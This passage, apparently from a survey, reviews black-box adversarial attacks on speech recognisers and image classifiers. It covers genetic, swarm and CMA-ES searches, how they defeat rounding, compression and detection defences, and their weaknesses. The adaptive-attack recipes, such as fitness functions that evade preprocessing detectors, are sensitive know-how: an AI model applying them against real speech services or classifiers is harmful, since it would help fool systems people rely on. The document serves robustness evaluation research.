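Taori and colleagues also report 89.25% similarity between the final text and the target. Their calculation divides the edit distance by the length of the original transcript, which makes errors in a short target look small. If they divided by the length of the target instead, 2.3 edits in a two-word target of ten characters would mean 77% similarity.

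The altered recordings had a mean correlation of 94.6% with the originals, which sounds almost perfect but allows a good deal of noise. If the noise is unrelated to the speech, a correlation r corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of

signal power / noise power = r² / (1 − r²)

For r = 0.946, the speech has about 8.5 times the power of the noise, a ratio of 9.3 decibels (dB). Du and colleagues cite a music-industry threshold of 20 dB for imperceptible noise, which is a ratio of 100. High-frequency noise is harder to hear than this comparison suggests, but Taori and colleagues did not run a listening test.

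The attack also read DeepSpeech's logits for every frame and targeted greedy decoding, two advantages that an outsider would often lack. DeepSpeech normally uses a beam search that tracks 500 possible texts at a time, so a recording that works against greedy decoding may produce different text in ordinary use. However, the 35% success rate does not show that DeepSpeech resists attack, because an earlier gradient-based attack by Carlini and Wagner succeeded on every recording, with a correlation of 99.9%.

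In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021) list about 300,000 queries per recording for the hybrid, which corresponds to 100 queries in each of 3,000 generations. They list the same number of queries but a 100% success rate for the selective gradient estimation attack introduced in *Towards Query Efficient Adversarial Attacks* (2021). If the test conditions were similar, better gradient estimates could explain much of the difference in success rate. Taori and colleagues did not run either stage of the hybrid alone, so their results do not show how much genetic search contributes.

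### Searching with transcripts alone

An attacker without frame probabilities cannot compute the CTC loss. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (Khare, Aralikatte and Mani, 2018) describes an attack that uses only the transcript. It scores each candidate on two measures instead of one. The first is the edit distance between the candidate's transcript and the target (or the original transcript, in an untargeted attack). The second is the acoustic distance from the original recording, computed from features that summarise the sound's spectrum in short windows.

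They keep the two measures separate instead of combining them into a single fitness. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. In a targeted attack, suppose candidate A has an edit distance of 3 and an acoustic distance of 10, B has 5 and 6, and C has 6 and 12. A and B both dominate C, but neither dominates the other, since A is closer to the target text and B sounds more like the original. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front.

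Khare and colleagues tested two ways of choosing parents. Their multi-objective genetic algorithm (MOGA) pairs candidates by their ranks on the two measures or by roulette-wheel selection. NSGA-II, a widely used alternative, ranks candidates by dominance and gives priority to those in less crowded parts of the front. Both versions start with 100 noisy copies of the recording, keep the best 30 after each generation, and run for at most 50 generations.

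Each pair of parents produces three children by averaging, one with equal weights and two that weight one parent twice as heavily as the other. Averaging two parents with equally strong but unrelated noise halves the noise power. This automatically improves the acoustic measure, but it can weaken the changes that affect the transcript. Mutation then adds new noise to each sample with probability 0.005.

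Edit distance measures progress much more coarsely than CTC loss. A candidate can move most of the way towards a different character without changing the transcript, so its edit distance stays the same. The acoustic measure still separates candidates with the same edit distance, but it ranks the quieter one higher, even though that one may have made less progress.

The Pareto front can also include a recording that does not fool the recogniser, because a nearly unaltered recording has an excellent acoustic score. Khare and colleagues choose at random among final candidates that do not dominate one another. A tester should instead set a noise limit and return the candidate within it whose transcript best meets the attack's goal.

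They attacked 100 Common Voice recordings on DeepSpeech and on a recogniser built with Kaldi, an open-source speech toolkit. The results were as follows:

| Attack and recogniser | Word errors, MOGA | Word errors, NSGA-II |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, DeepSpeech | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Untargeted, Kaldi | 3.9 | 4.68 |
| Targeted, DeepSpeech | 2.14 | 1.5 |
| Targeted, Kaldi | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Khare and colleagues call these figures word error rates, but the figures appear to be the mean number of word errors per recording. A standard word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct text, so 5.4 would mean 540%. Khare and colleagues give the distance between the original and target texts as about five to six, slightly more than the number of words in the original, and describe the final texts as a certain number of words away from their targets.

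The 980% increase that Khare and colleagues report for DeepSpeech is therefore a rise from 0.5 to 5.4 word errors per recording. The sentences are about five words long, so almost every word was wrong. The targeted results are harder to interpret because the paper gives no exact success rate. In its examples, one recording produced its target "a cat" exactly, while another produced "all of these shapes" instead of "all of these". The paper also gives distances from the targets of 1.0 word for DeepSpeech and 1.83 for Kaldi, which are lower than the figures in the table, and doesn't explain the difference.

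The altered recordings had a correlation of 0.97 or 0.98 with the originals, which corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 12 to 14 dB. In a test with 27 listeners, people distinguished altered recordings from originals only half the time, no better than guessing. But their transcripts of the altered recordings contained 1.5 word errors on average, and there is no comparable figure for the originals. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the recordings sounded natural than that the noise had no effect on comprehension.

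Khare and colleagues criticise the hybrid for needing logits and knowledge of the loss function, and call it a grey-box attack at best. This objection is fair if the target is a commercial service. Zheng and colleagues found that the services of Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek returned only a transcript. Google and Microsoft also returned a confidence score, but computing the CTC loss requires probabilities for every frame. The objection matters less to an evaluator who owns the model and can read those probabilities. Knowing the loss function is also a small requirement, since CTC is published and the attacker can compute the loss without the model's weights.

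Khare and colleagues also ran the hybrid on their own recordings and targets, where it ended with 5.0 word errors. The texts were only five or six words apart before the attack, so the hybrid made almost no progress. This is far worse than the 2.3 character edits that Taori and colleagues report. But Khare and colleagues allowed targets longer than two words and do not say how many generations they gave the hybrid, so the comparison does not show that searching with transcripts works better than searching with CTC loss.

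### Later evolutionary and swarm attacks

SirenAttack replaces the genetic algorithm with particle swarm optimisation. Each candidate, called a particle, moves through the space of possible noise signals based on its previous direction, the best position it has found and the best position the whole swarm has found. Du and colleagues used 25 particles for 30 iterations per run and allowed up to 300 runs, for a maximum of 225,000 queries.

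The gradient-free version of SirenAttack succeeded on 95.25% of targeted attempts against a keyword network, compared with 87% for Alzantot and colleagues' attack. But Du and colleagues set the noise limit to 800, about three times Alzantot and colleagues' limit of 255 if both are in 16-bit units, so the higher success rate is not evidence that particle swarms search better. SirenAttack also succeeded on every DeepSpeech recording, but that version used gradients in its second stage. Du and colleagues tested the gradient-free version only on classifiers.

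An attacker who plays noise near a person who is speaking can rarely start it at exactly the right moment, and noise from the attack of Alzantot and colleagues lost its effect after even a small delay. Ishida and Ono (2020) addressed this problem in *Adjust-free adversarial example generation in speech recognition using evolutionary multi-objective optimization*.

Ishida and Ono test each candidate at nine random time shifts of up to half a second. Their untargeted attack minimises three quantities: the correct word's mean score, the variation in that score between shifts, and the acoustic change. Reducing the variation matters because an attack with a low mean score can still fail at a few shifts. With 100 candidates and 2,000 generations, the attack could use up to 1.8 million queries per recording.

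Ishida and Ono counted the attack as successful when the correct word's score was below 0.49, the average of the highest scores among the wrong words. By this measure, the attack worked at every tested delay for six of the ten words. But the classifier can still choose the correct word when its score is below 0.49, if no other word scores higher. Recording the predicted word at each delay would have given a more reliable result.

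Zheng and colleagues attacked commercial speech recognition services using only the transcripts those services returned. Like related attacks, their attack, Occam, starts from a sound the service already transcribes as the target, then moves it towards the original recording while keeping that transcript. Success is easy to achieve this way, so the amount of remaining noise is more informative than the success rate.

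Occam uses an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, which learns from earlier steps which values should change together. Learning this is difficult with tens of thousands of audio samples, so Occam divides them into groups and optimises one group at a time. On five services, with ten recordings each and at most 30,000 queries per recording, it reached a mean signal-to-noise ratio of 14.37 dB. CMA-ES without the groups reached 7.11 dB, and differential evolution, another evolutionary method, reached 6.37 dB. All three methods produced the target transcript every time. Occam's noise power was about a fifth of that of plain CMA-ES, which suggests that dividing the problem mattered more than the choice of evolutionary method.

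Biolková and Nguyen attacked a newer recogniser based on a transformer. Their method trains a small network to predict how much noise in a given direction is needed to change the transcript. In untargeted attacks with 5,000 queries per recording, it left much less noise in the recordings than Bayesian optimisation did. They criticised earlier evolutionary attacks for using too many queries, but did not compare their method with one.

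### Tests on current recognisers

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022) warned that the single-word attack of Alzantot and colleagues might not work on newer systems. Research evaluations from 2025 and 2026 have done little to settle whether it does. Another survey, *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025), still uses the 2018 attack by Khare and colleagues as its example of evolutionary search on speech.

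*From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) includes a new test of SMACK, an attack that combines genetic search with gradient estimation to alter the rhythm and intonation of speech. The attack succeeded on 87.6% of 500 recordings, close to the 88.3% in the original work. But the target was DeepSpeech 2, which predates transformer-based recognisers. The version tested had a word error rate of 10.5% on ordinary speech from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) gives a rate below 2% on clean LibriSpeech recordings for Wav2Vec 2.0, a more recent recogniser.

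In *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026) come closest to testing the older approach on a current type of recogniser. They attacked the smallest version of Whisper, OpenAI's transformer-based recogniser, using only its transcripts. One of their attacks evolves the waveform directly, with 100 candidates and at most 100 generations. It changed the transcripts of 99 of 100 sentences, after a mean of 7,039 queries.

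In this attack on Whisper, any change in the transcript counted as a success. Ten listeners rated the sound quality of the altered recordings 1.24 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.92 for the unaltered speech. The attack mixes the recording with random noise and, if it starts like the paper's main method, gives the noise about half the weight at first. Unlike the keyword attack of Alzantot and colleagues, it does not limit the perturbation to a small size. Almost any recogniser would make mistakes on such recordings, so the result does not show that faint noise can fool Whisper.

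The main method, GATAS, avoids audible noise by evolving the input to a speech synthesiser. Each sound in the sentence gets a weight that controls how far its pronunciation moves from the original. For a typical sentence, the genetic algorithm searches over a few dozen weights instead of tens of thousands of audio samples. GATAS changed 98% of the transcripts with a mean of 5,067 queries, and listeners rated the technical quality of its audio at 4.81.

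But these recordings may not all be adversarial examples. GATAS changes how words sound, so a different transcript could reasonably reflect the changed speech. In one example, Whisper transcribed "grand season for hikes" as "grand Caesar for Heiks". The listeners rated how coherent the speech was but did not transcribe it. Asking people to transcribe the same recordings would show whether they still heard the original words.

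Wilbrand Peña and colleagues also adapted SMACK to Whisper. The attack changed every transcript with 300 queries, but the quality rating was only 1.31. They replaced SMACK's original goal of producing chosen target phrases with an untargeted one, so the result is not a fair test of SMACK as designed.

Most other recent work uses different methods. *Hearing the Unspoken* describes gradient-based objectives as typical in studies of Wav2Vec 2.0 and Whisper. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) uses a small version of Whisper to create attack recordings, then applies them to other recognisers. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) trains short sounds that make Whisper stop transcribing early.

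No published study appears to have repeated the targeted DeepSpeech experiments of Taori et al. or Khare et al. on a current recogniser, so the 35% success rate is weak evidence of how often the hybrid would succeed today.

Wav2Vec 2.0 would be a convenient place to start because developers commonly train it for transcription with CTC, so the hybrid could keep its fitness function. Whisper has no CTC output. It produces text in short pieces called tokens, and each token's probability depends on the audio and the tokens before it. An evaluator with a local copy could use the summed log probabilities of the target's tokens as fitness. Either test should use a fixed noise limit and the recogniser's normal decoder, and count how many transcripts match the target exactly. Listeners should also transcribe both the altered and the original recordings.

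## Testing defences that cannot be differentiated

Some defences alter every input before it reaches the model to try to erase the attacker's changes. Two simple ones for images are bit-depth reduction, which rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels, and JPEG compression. Both involve rounding, which has no useful derivative, so ordinary gradient-based attacks fail against them. Researchers still use both as baselines. For example, *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) compares a new defence with 3-bit colour and with JPEG at quality 75 out of 100.

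An attacker with the model's weights can get around the missing derivative. Athalye and colleagues apply the real rounding when they compute the scores, but compute the gradient as if the rounding had changed nothing. This works because the rounded image stays close to the original. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) instead replaces JPEG with a differentiable version and reports that its JPEG-defended CIFAR-10 model had 0% accuracy under attack. An attacker with only the scores can use neither method without knowing which transformation the defender uses. A genetic attack doesn't require this knowledge, provided that its mutations still change the scores.

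### What rounding does to a mutation

A 3-bit quantiser rounds each value between 0 and 1 to the nearest of eight levels, spaced 1/7 apart. Its output jumps at the thresholds halfway between levels and stays constant everywhere else. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, and a backward pass through the quantiser gives a gradient of zero for every pixel.

In the following example, ε is 0.05 and a mutation can shift a value by at most 0.02:

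| Original value | Allowed range | Before mutation | After mutation | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.42 to 0.52 | 0.490 | 0.505 | 0.429, then 0.571 |
| 0.62 | 0.57 to 0.67 | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.571 both times |
| 0.28 | 0.23 to 0.33 | 0.290 | 0.305 | 0.286 both times |

The first mutation crosses the threshold at 0.5, so a shift of only 0.015 changes the classifier's input by 0.143. The second moves its pixel closer to the threshold at 0.643 but has no effect yet, so selection cannot favour it. It may still help later if the child survives for other reasons. The third mutation cannot help, because no threshold lies within ε of that pixel's original value. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is true of about 30% of pixels.

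A whole image has so many values that some mutations almost always cross a threshold. With ρ = 0.05, about 154 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values mutate in each child. The average shift is 0.01, or 7% of the distance between levels, so about 11 values cross. The chance that none does is about one in 50,000. Candidates therefore nearly always have different scores, so selection can rank them. A tester can check this by logging how often a child's scores exactly match those of an unmutated copy. If they often match, the mutation range is too small for the quantiser.

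JPEG rounds the strengths of patterns instead of pixel values. It divides the image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and measures how strongly each block contains each of 64 patterns, from flat colour to fine stripes. It then rounds each strength to a multiple of a step size, which is usually larger for finer patterns. This tends to round weak, fine-grained noise to zero, while smoother changes are more likely to survive. GenAttack's coarse noise grid on ImageNet should help its changes survive JPEG, because enlarging the grid makes them smooth.

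### GenAttack against bit-depth reduction and JPEG

Alzantot and colleagues ran GenAttack against the complete defended models, so the scores it used for selection already included the effect of the rounding. The attacks were targeted, and the query counts are medians over successful runs:

| Defence | ε | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 queries | ImageNet success | ImageNet queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
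| None | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 | 100% | 11,081 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 93% | 2,796 | 95% | 16,301 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.15 | 88% | 3,541 | 89% | 23,822 |

Bit-depth reduction stopped few attacks but multiplied the median number of queries by 3.5 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on ImageNet. A genetic attack can therefore break both defences using only the classifier's output scores.

The JPEG result is not comparable with the others because the test allowed changes three times as large. An ε of 0.15 permits a shift of 38 on the 0 to 255 scale, more than twice the maximum in the 2017 competition that Alzantot and colleagues cite to justify an ε of 0.05. JPEG still reduced the success rate, so it would probably have stopped more attacks at 0.05, but the paper gives no result for that limit. The two defences cannot be safely ranked by extrapolation either. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong,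 Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested 16 models with 15 attacks and found that the more robust of two defences at one perturbation limit can be the less robust at another.

The strength of the bit-depth defence is also uncertain. Alzantot and colleagues write that "3 bits were reduced", which could mean that three bits remained, as in the usual version of the defence, or that the defence removed three of the eight. Removing three would leave 32 levels, 0.032 apart. With an ε of 0.05, every pixel not close to black or white could then cross at least two thresholds. Anyone who repeats the test should report the number of levels.

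### Whether gradient estimation also works

Alzantot and colleagues ran ZOO against the same two defences on ImageNet. It succeeded on 8% of images with bit-depth reduction and 0% with JPEG compression. They state that attacks that estimate gradients, including AutoZOOM and the attack of Ilyas and colleagues, "cannot be directly applied" to models with non-differentiable transformations.

ZOO's failure is weak support for this claim. In their own experiment, ZOO succeeded on only 18% of images even without a defence, while Tu and colleagues got 76% from it with other settings. Rounding also affects ZOO more than most attacks because ZOO changes one value at a time. If it moves a single pixel value by 0.0001 in each direction, the two versions fall on opposite sides of a rounding threshold about once in 700 attempts. Otherwise, the measured slope is exactly zero. When the value does cross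 a threshold, dividing the jump by such a small distance gives a slope hundreds of times too steep. ZOO's coarse grid makes crossings more common on ImageNet, since each grid value moves many pixels, but the slopes remain erratic.

Attacks that nudge all values at once in random directions avoid most of this problem. They estimate the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the average of J over random nudges:

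J_σ(x) = average of J(x + σu)

gradient of J_σ(x) = average of J(x + σu) · u / σ

As before, σ is the size of the nudge and u contains random numbers from a normal distribution. The second formula doesn't contain a derivative of J, so it holds even if J has jumps. Suppose J depends on one pixel and jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold 0.5. If the pixel is at 0.49, the true slope is zero. The smoothed slope is about 24 for σ = 0.01 and 8 for σ = 0.05, and both point towards the threshold. For σ = 0.001 it is practically zero, because a nudge would have to be ten standard deviations long to reach the threshold.

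Even a small σ can work on a full image, because some pixels are always close to a threshold. With σ = 0.001 and a 3-bit quantiser, each random nudge of an Inception-v3 input moves about 1,500 of its 268,203 values across a threshold. The difference in loss is then informative, though noisier than on a smooth model.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) provide the clearest test in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They defended an ImageNet classifier with JPEG compression at quality 75 and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, a nineteenth of GenAttack's limit. The defended classifier correctly classified 15% of adversarial images built on the undefended one. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they attacked it directly with SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which nudges every value up or down at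 random and averages the resulting slopes.

The claim that gradient estimation cannot be applied is therefore wrong. However, Uesato and colleagues ran untargeted attacks and were not trying to save queries. They ran SPSA with batches of 8,192 for up to 100 rounds, which allows more than 800,000 queries per image, although many attacks finished in fewer than ten rounds.

They also compared three attacks on an undefended ImageNet model, using 100 images. With batches of 256, SPSA reduced the model's accuracy to 29%, the natural evolution strategies attack of Ilyas and colleagues to 30%, and ZOO to 72%. ZOO was much the weakest of the three even without a defence, which makes it a poor choice to represent the others.

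A narrower claim, that rounding makes gradient estimation more expensive, has good support. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) reports untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 1,000 images and at most 10,000 queries each:

| Attack | Success without defence | Success with JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| Natural evolution strategies | 95.5% | 47.3% |
| Random directions, full resolution | 97.7% | 41.5% |
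| Random directions, 50 × 50 grid | 99.1% | 70.4% |

JPEG compression stopped about half of the attacks that searched at full resolution. Searching on a coarser grid made little difference on the undefended model but a large difference against JPEG, as expected if JPEG mainly removes fine detail. Part of GenAttack's success on ImageNet may come from its coarse grid rather than from genetic search. The JPEG experiments limited the Euclidean size of the change and accepted any wrong class, so their success rates are not comparable with GenAttack's.

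With still fewer queries, JPEG can appear to be a strong defence. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023) tested SPSA with 20 rounds of 40 nudged copies per image. Under attack, one network had 2.5% accuracy without a defence and 79.1% with JPEG, while another had 39.7% and 47.9%. The attack was too weak to break the second network even without a defence, so its failure against JPEG is weak evidence that the defence works. A better starting point can make up for a small query budget. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020) describes an attack that starts from an example built on another model and refines it with queries. It still succeeded nearly 99% of the time against defences including JPEG, which greatly weakened the attacks it was compared with.

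Defences that cannot be differentiated can also weaken gradient-free search, although Alzantot and colleagues call GenAttack "impervious" to gradient manipulation. *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients* (2021) tests a defence that hides some of a network's parameters in analog hardware. On CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to 15,000 queries per image, the defence lowered the success rates of two gradient-estimation attacks by 5 and 10 percentage points, and that of a search that does not estimate gradients by 30 points, to 70%. That search was still the strongest of the three attacks.

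None of these experiments compares GenAttack with a random-direction attack on the same defended model with the same goal, ε and query budget. GenAttack might need fewer queries against rounding, because its mutations are usually larger than the changes used to estimate a gradient, but this has not been measured.

### QuEry Attack against three image transformations

Lapid and colleagues tested their untargeted attack on Inception-v3 with JPEG at quality 70, 3-bit colour, and spatial smoothing, which averages neighbouring pixels over a 5-pixel window. They too queried the defended model during the attack. At ε = 6/255, the success rates and median query counts were as follows:

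| Defence | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 queries | ImageNet success | ImageNet queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 428 | 99.5% | 276 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 93.5% | 287 | 99.5% | 311 |
| 3-bit colour | 96.0% | 72 | 99.5% | 145 |
| Spatial smoothing | 99.0% | 6 | 99.5% | 144 |

Most of the defended models were easier to attack than the undefended one. With 3-bit colour, the attack needed about half as many queries on ImageNet and a sixth as many on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that a pixel that crosses a threshold jumps by 36 on the 0 to 255 scale, six times the limit ε. Another is that the transformations lower the classifier's confidence even on images that have not been attacked. In Dong and colleagues' benchmark, bit-depth reduction cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy on such images from 78.0% to 61.8%, and JPEG compression cut it to 77.3%.

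This loss of accuracy can also inflate an untargeted success rate, because errors caused by the defence itself would count as successful attacks. Lapid and colleagues prevented this by attacking only images that the defended model classified correctly.

Lapid and colleagues' results are better evidence about the striped images from which QuEry Attack starts than about genetic search. At ε = 12/255 and 18/255, every median query count against the defences was 27 or lower, so more than half of those attacks ended within the first generation of 70 candidates, as on undefended ImageNet models. Even at 6/255, the highest median, 311 queries, corresponds to about five generations. Spatial smoothing also doesn't test whether the attack can cope with missing gradients, because averaging neighbouring pixels is a linear operation with an exact gradient, although Lapid and colleagues list it among the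 non-differentiable defences.

### Gradients through speech features

In January 2018, Alzantot and colleagues gave a similar reason for using a genetic algorithm on spoken keywords. Their target network receives mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which are computed from the waveform and summarise the sound's spectrum in short frames. They wrote that the two layers computing these features "are not differentiable" and that there is no efficient way to compute a gradient through them.

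The MFCC calculation does have a gradient, however. It cuts the recording into frames, measures the energy at each frequency with a Fourier transform, and adds up the energy in bands spaced roughly as people hear pitch. It then takes the logarithm of each band's total and applies a cosine transform. Every step is differentiable as long as a small constant is added before the logarithm, which is undefined at zero. A software library may lack the code to compute the gradient, but an attacker with the weights can write that code.

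Days later, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, differentiated through all of DeepSpeech, from the waveform through the spectral features to the CTC loss. They attacked 100 recordings with ten target phrases each and succeeded every time. The loudest added noise was on average 31 decibels below the loudest speech, about a thirty-fifth of its amplitude. But they found that the spectral features and the recurrent network make the loss highly nonlinear, so a single gradient step could not produce a chosen phrase and the attack took up to 5,000 steps.

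The genetic attack on the keyword network is therefore still useful to someone who lacks the weights, but the features are no reason for an evaluator who has the weights to avoid gradients. Evaluators should not treat the attack's 87% success rate as a measure of the network's robustness without also running a gradient-based test.

MP3 compression involves rounding, so Carlini and Wagner treated it as Athalye and colleagues treated JPEG. They ran the real compression when computing the transcript and ignored it when computing the gradient. The resulting recordings kept their target transcripts after compression, but the noise was about 15 decibels louder, or 5.6 times the amplitude.

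### Replaying genetic examples through audio defences

Two groups tested audio processing as a defence against examples from the genetic keyword attack. Both built the examples against the undefended network, then replayed them through the defence. If the examples still work, the defence has failed, but if they stop working, the test shows only that noise evolved without the defence is fragile. Replaying examples can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that cleans images with a neural network, and the defended classifier kept 75% accuracy on replayed examples but 0% when they attacked it directly.

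Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, rounded each audio sample to the nearest multiple of 256. The success rate of the genetic algorithm's adversarial examples fell from 84% to 2.1%, and 63.8% of them regained their correct label. Accuracy on ordinary clips fell only from 89.2% to 89.0%. Halving the sampling rate instead reduced the attack's success rate to 3.2%, and replacing each sample with the median of its neighbours reduced it to 2.7%.

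The settings of this experiment almost guaranteed a good result for rounding. Yang and colleagues limited the noise to a magnitude of 5. If that is in the same units as the rounding step of 256, the noise would on average leave the rounded values of at least 98% of samples unchanged. The original attack allowed a shift of up to 255, enough to push any sample across a rounding threshold. A genetic attack that queried the rounded model could use those crossings, as GenAttack does with images, but Yang and colleagues did not try this.

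They did attack the defences directly on DeepSpeech, using gradients. For rounding, they searched for changes that were whole multiples of 256. They used 50 recordings from each of two collections, LibriSpeech and Common Voice:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Peak noise relative to peak speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | not given | −36 dB |
| Half the sampling rate | 90% to 92% | −21 dB |
| Median of neighbouring samples | 96% to 98% | −23 to −24 dB |
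| Rounding to multiples of 256 | 98% to 100% | −9 to −11 dB |

These defences do not stop the attack from producing its target transcript, and Yang and colleagues conclude that they are ineffective. But rounding forced the attack to raise its peak noise from about 1.6% of the speech's peak amplitude to roughly 30%, which listeners would probably notice. With a fixed noise limit, far fewer attacks might have succeeded.

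Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018), in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, used compression and filtering to detect attacks instead of removing them. Their detector classifies a clip before and after processing and flags it if the answer changes. They tested it on 1,800 genetic examples, 20 for each pair of source and target words, and 1,800 ordinary clips. The last column follows from the recall (the share of attacks flagged) and precision (the share of flagged clips that were attacks) that they report:

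| Processing | Attacks flagged | Precision | Ordinary clips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band-pass filter | 40.6% | 97.3% | 1.1% |
| MP3 | 70.7% | 93.7% | 4.8% |
| AAC | 81.2% | 95.0% | 4.3% |
| Opus | 81.8% | 94.5% | 4.8% |
| Stereo panning and 1% lengthening | 82.4% | 95.8% | 3.6% |
| Speex | 88.5% | 93.7% | 6.0% |
| At least two of the six | 91.2% | 93.5% | 6.3% |

Speex, a format designed for speech, detected the most attacks of any single method. The precision figures depend on half of the test clips being attacks. If only one clip in 1,000 were an attack, the combined detector would raise about 69 false alarms for each attack it caught. Many of those false alarms would still identify clips that the keyword network misclassifies, because it classified only 40.4% of the wrongly flagged clips correctly.

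The attacks that evaded the combined detector had noise at lower frequencies, closer to those of speech. Rajaratnam and colleagues recognise that an attacker could aim for such noise, and that adaptive attacks have broken similar detectors for images. A genetic attack could adapt to a single-method detector by classifying each candidate before and after processing and using the lower of the target's two log margins as fitness. A positive value would mean that both versions produce the target word, so the detector would not flag the clip. This takes two queries per candidate, or seven if the attack must pass all six methods.

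### Comparing part of a recording with the whole

Yang and colleagues propose another detector, temporal dependency, for full sentences. It transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. For ordinary speech, the two should nearly match. In one of their examples, an altered recording produced "this is an adversarial example", but its first half produced "thes on adequate".

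With the cut at the halfway point, the detector scored an attack as more suspicious than an ordinary recording in about 93% of random pairs. Yang and colleagues tested it on gradient-based attacks. They did not test it on keyword examples made with a genetic algorithm, because a one-second clip of a single word has no useful first half.

They also designed attacks against the detector and concluded that it resisted them, particularly if the cut was random. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a fault in those attacks because they sometimes failed even with no limit on the noise. With unlimited noise, an attack should always succeed, if only by drowning out the speech. They wrote their own version, which lowers the loss for the target phrase on the full recording and, at the same time, the loss for the start of that phrase on the part before the cut. To handle random cuts, it does this for cuts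 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the recording.

The new attack produced the target phrase and fooled the detector every time. The median peak noise was 46 on the 16-bit scale, compared with 41 without the detector. Both groups had minimised much the same combination of losses, so their results probably differed because of the implementation. Given the new attack's success, *WaveGuard* (2021), which introduces a later audio defence, describes temporal dependency as ineffective.

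The genetic stage of Taori and colleagues' hybrid attack could also use this combination as its fitness function. Each candidate would then need four queries, one for the full recording and one for each of the three shorter versions.

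## Testing defences that add randomness

A classifier defended by rounding or JPEG compression returns the same scores each time it receives the same image. Other defences make random changes, so the scores for the same input vary from query to query. A genetic attack doesn't need gradients, but it ranks its candidates by their scores, so this variation makes the ranking unreliable.

### How noise disrupts the ranking

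Suppose candidate A's true fitness, its average over the defence's randomness, is 0.1 higher than candidate B's. Each measurement adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A difference of 0.1 is realistic. GenAttack's median run on CIFAR-10 lasted about 160 generations, so if the target class's probability started near one in ten thousand, the best log margin rose by about 0.06 per generation.

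The errors in the two measurements combine, so the measured difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. That is seven times the real difference. If the attacker queries each candidate M times and averages the results, the chance of ranking them wrongly is

P(wrong) = Φ(−Δ√M / (σ√2))

Here Δ is the true difference, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues (2015) use the single-query version of this formula for the proofs in *The Benefit of Sex in Noisy Evolutionary Search*.

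| Queries per candidate | Chance of ranking A below B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 32 | 21% |
| 136 | 5% |

The last row comes from solving for M, which gives 2 × (1.645 × 0.5 / 0.1)² = 135.3. The 1.645 is used because 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. Comparing these two candidates with 95% reliability therefore takes 272 queries, 136 for each. Halving the true difference would quadruple that number.

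GenAttack's softmax selection amplifies the errors. At a temperature of 0.1, if noise alone makes the scores of two equally good candidates differ by 0.71, the higher-scoring one is about 1,200 times as likely to become a parent.

Elitism can go wrong if the attack stores the elite candidate's score, because one measurement that is too high by chance can keep a mediocre candidate in place for a long time. Suppose the elite has a true fitness of −2.0 but a stored score of −0.8. A child with a true fitness of −1.9 is better, but it replaces the elite only if its own measurement is at least 1.1 too high, which happens 1.4% of the time.

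If an attack measures the elite again in every generation, as GenAttack's released code does, it can discard the elite after one unlucky measurement, so elitism no longer guarantees that the best fitness never falls. An elite that is 0.1 better than each of five equal children gets the highest of the six scores only 21% of the time, and only 49% of the time even with 32 queries per candidate.

Noise can also trigger annealing too early. If an implementation compares each generation with the highest score so far, a score inflated by noise may go unbeaten for hundreds of generations. The attack then weakens its mutation even though the search is still making progress.

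### Resampling, larger populations and re-evaluation

Resampling, which averages M evaluations of each candidate, divides the variance of the noise by M but multiplies the number of queries by M. In *An Adaptive Re-evaluation Method for Evolution Strategy under Additive Noise*, Dinu, Patel and colleagues (2024) advise making M large enough that the remaining noise, σ/√M, is much smaller than the differences between candidates' scores, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one evaluation. Their method estimates σ before the search by evaluating one random input repeatedly, then adjusts M during the search.

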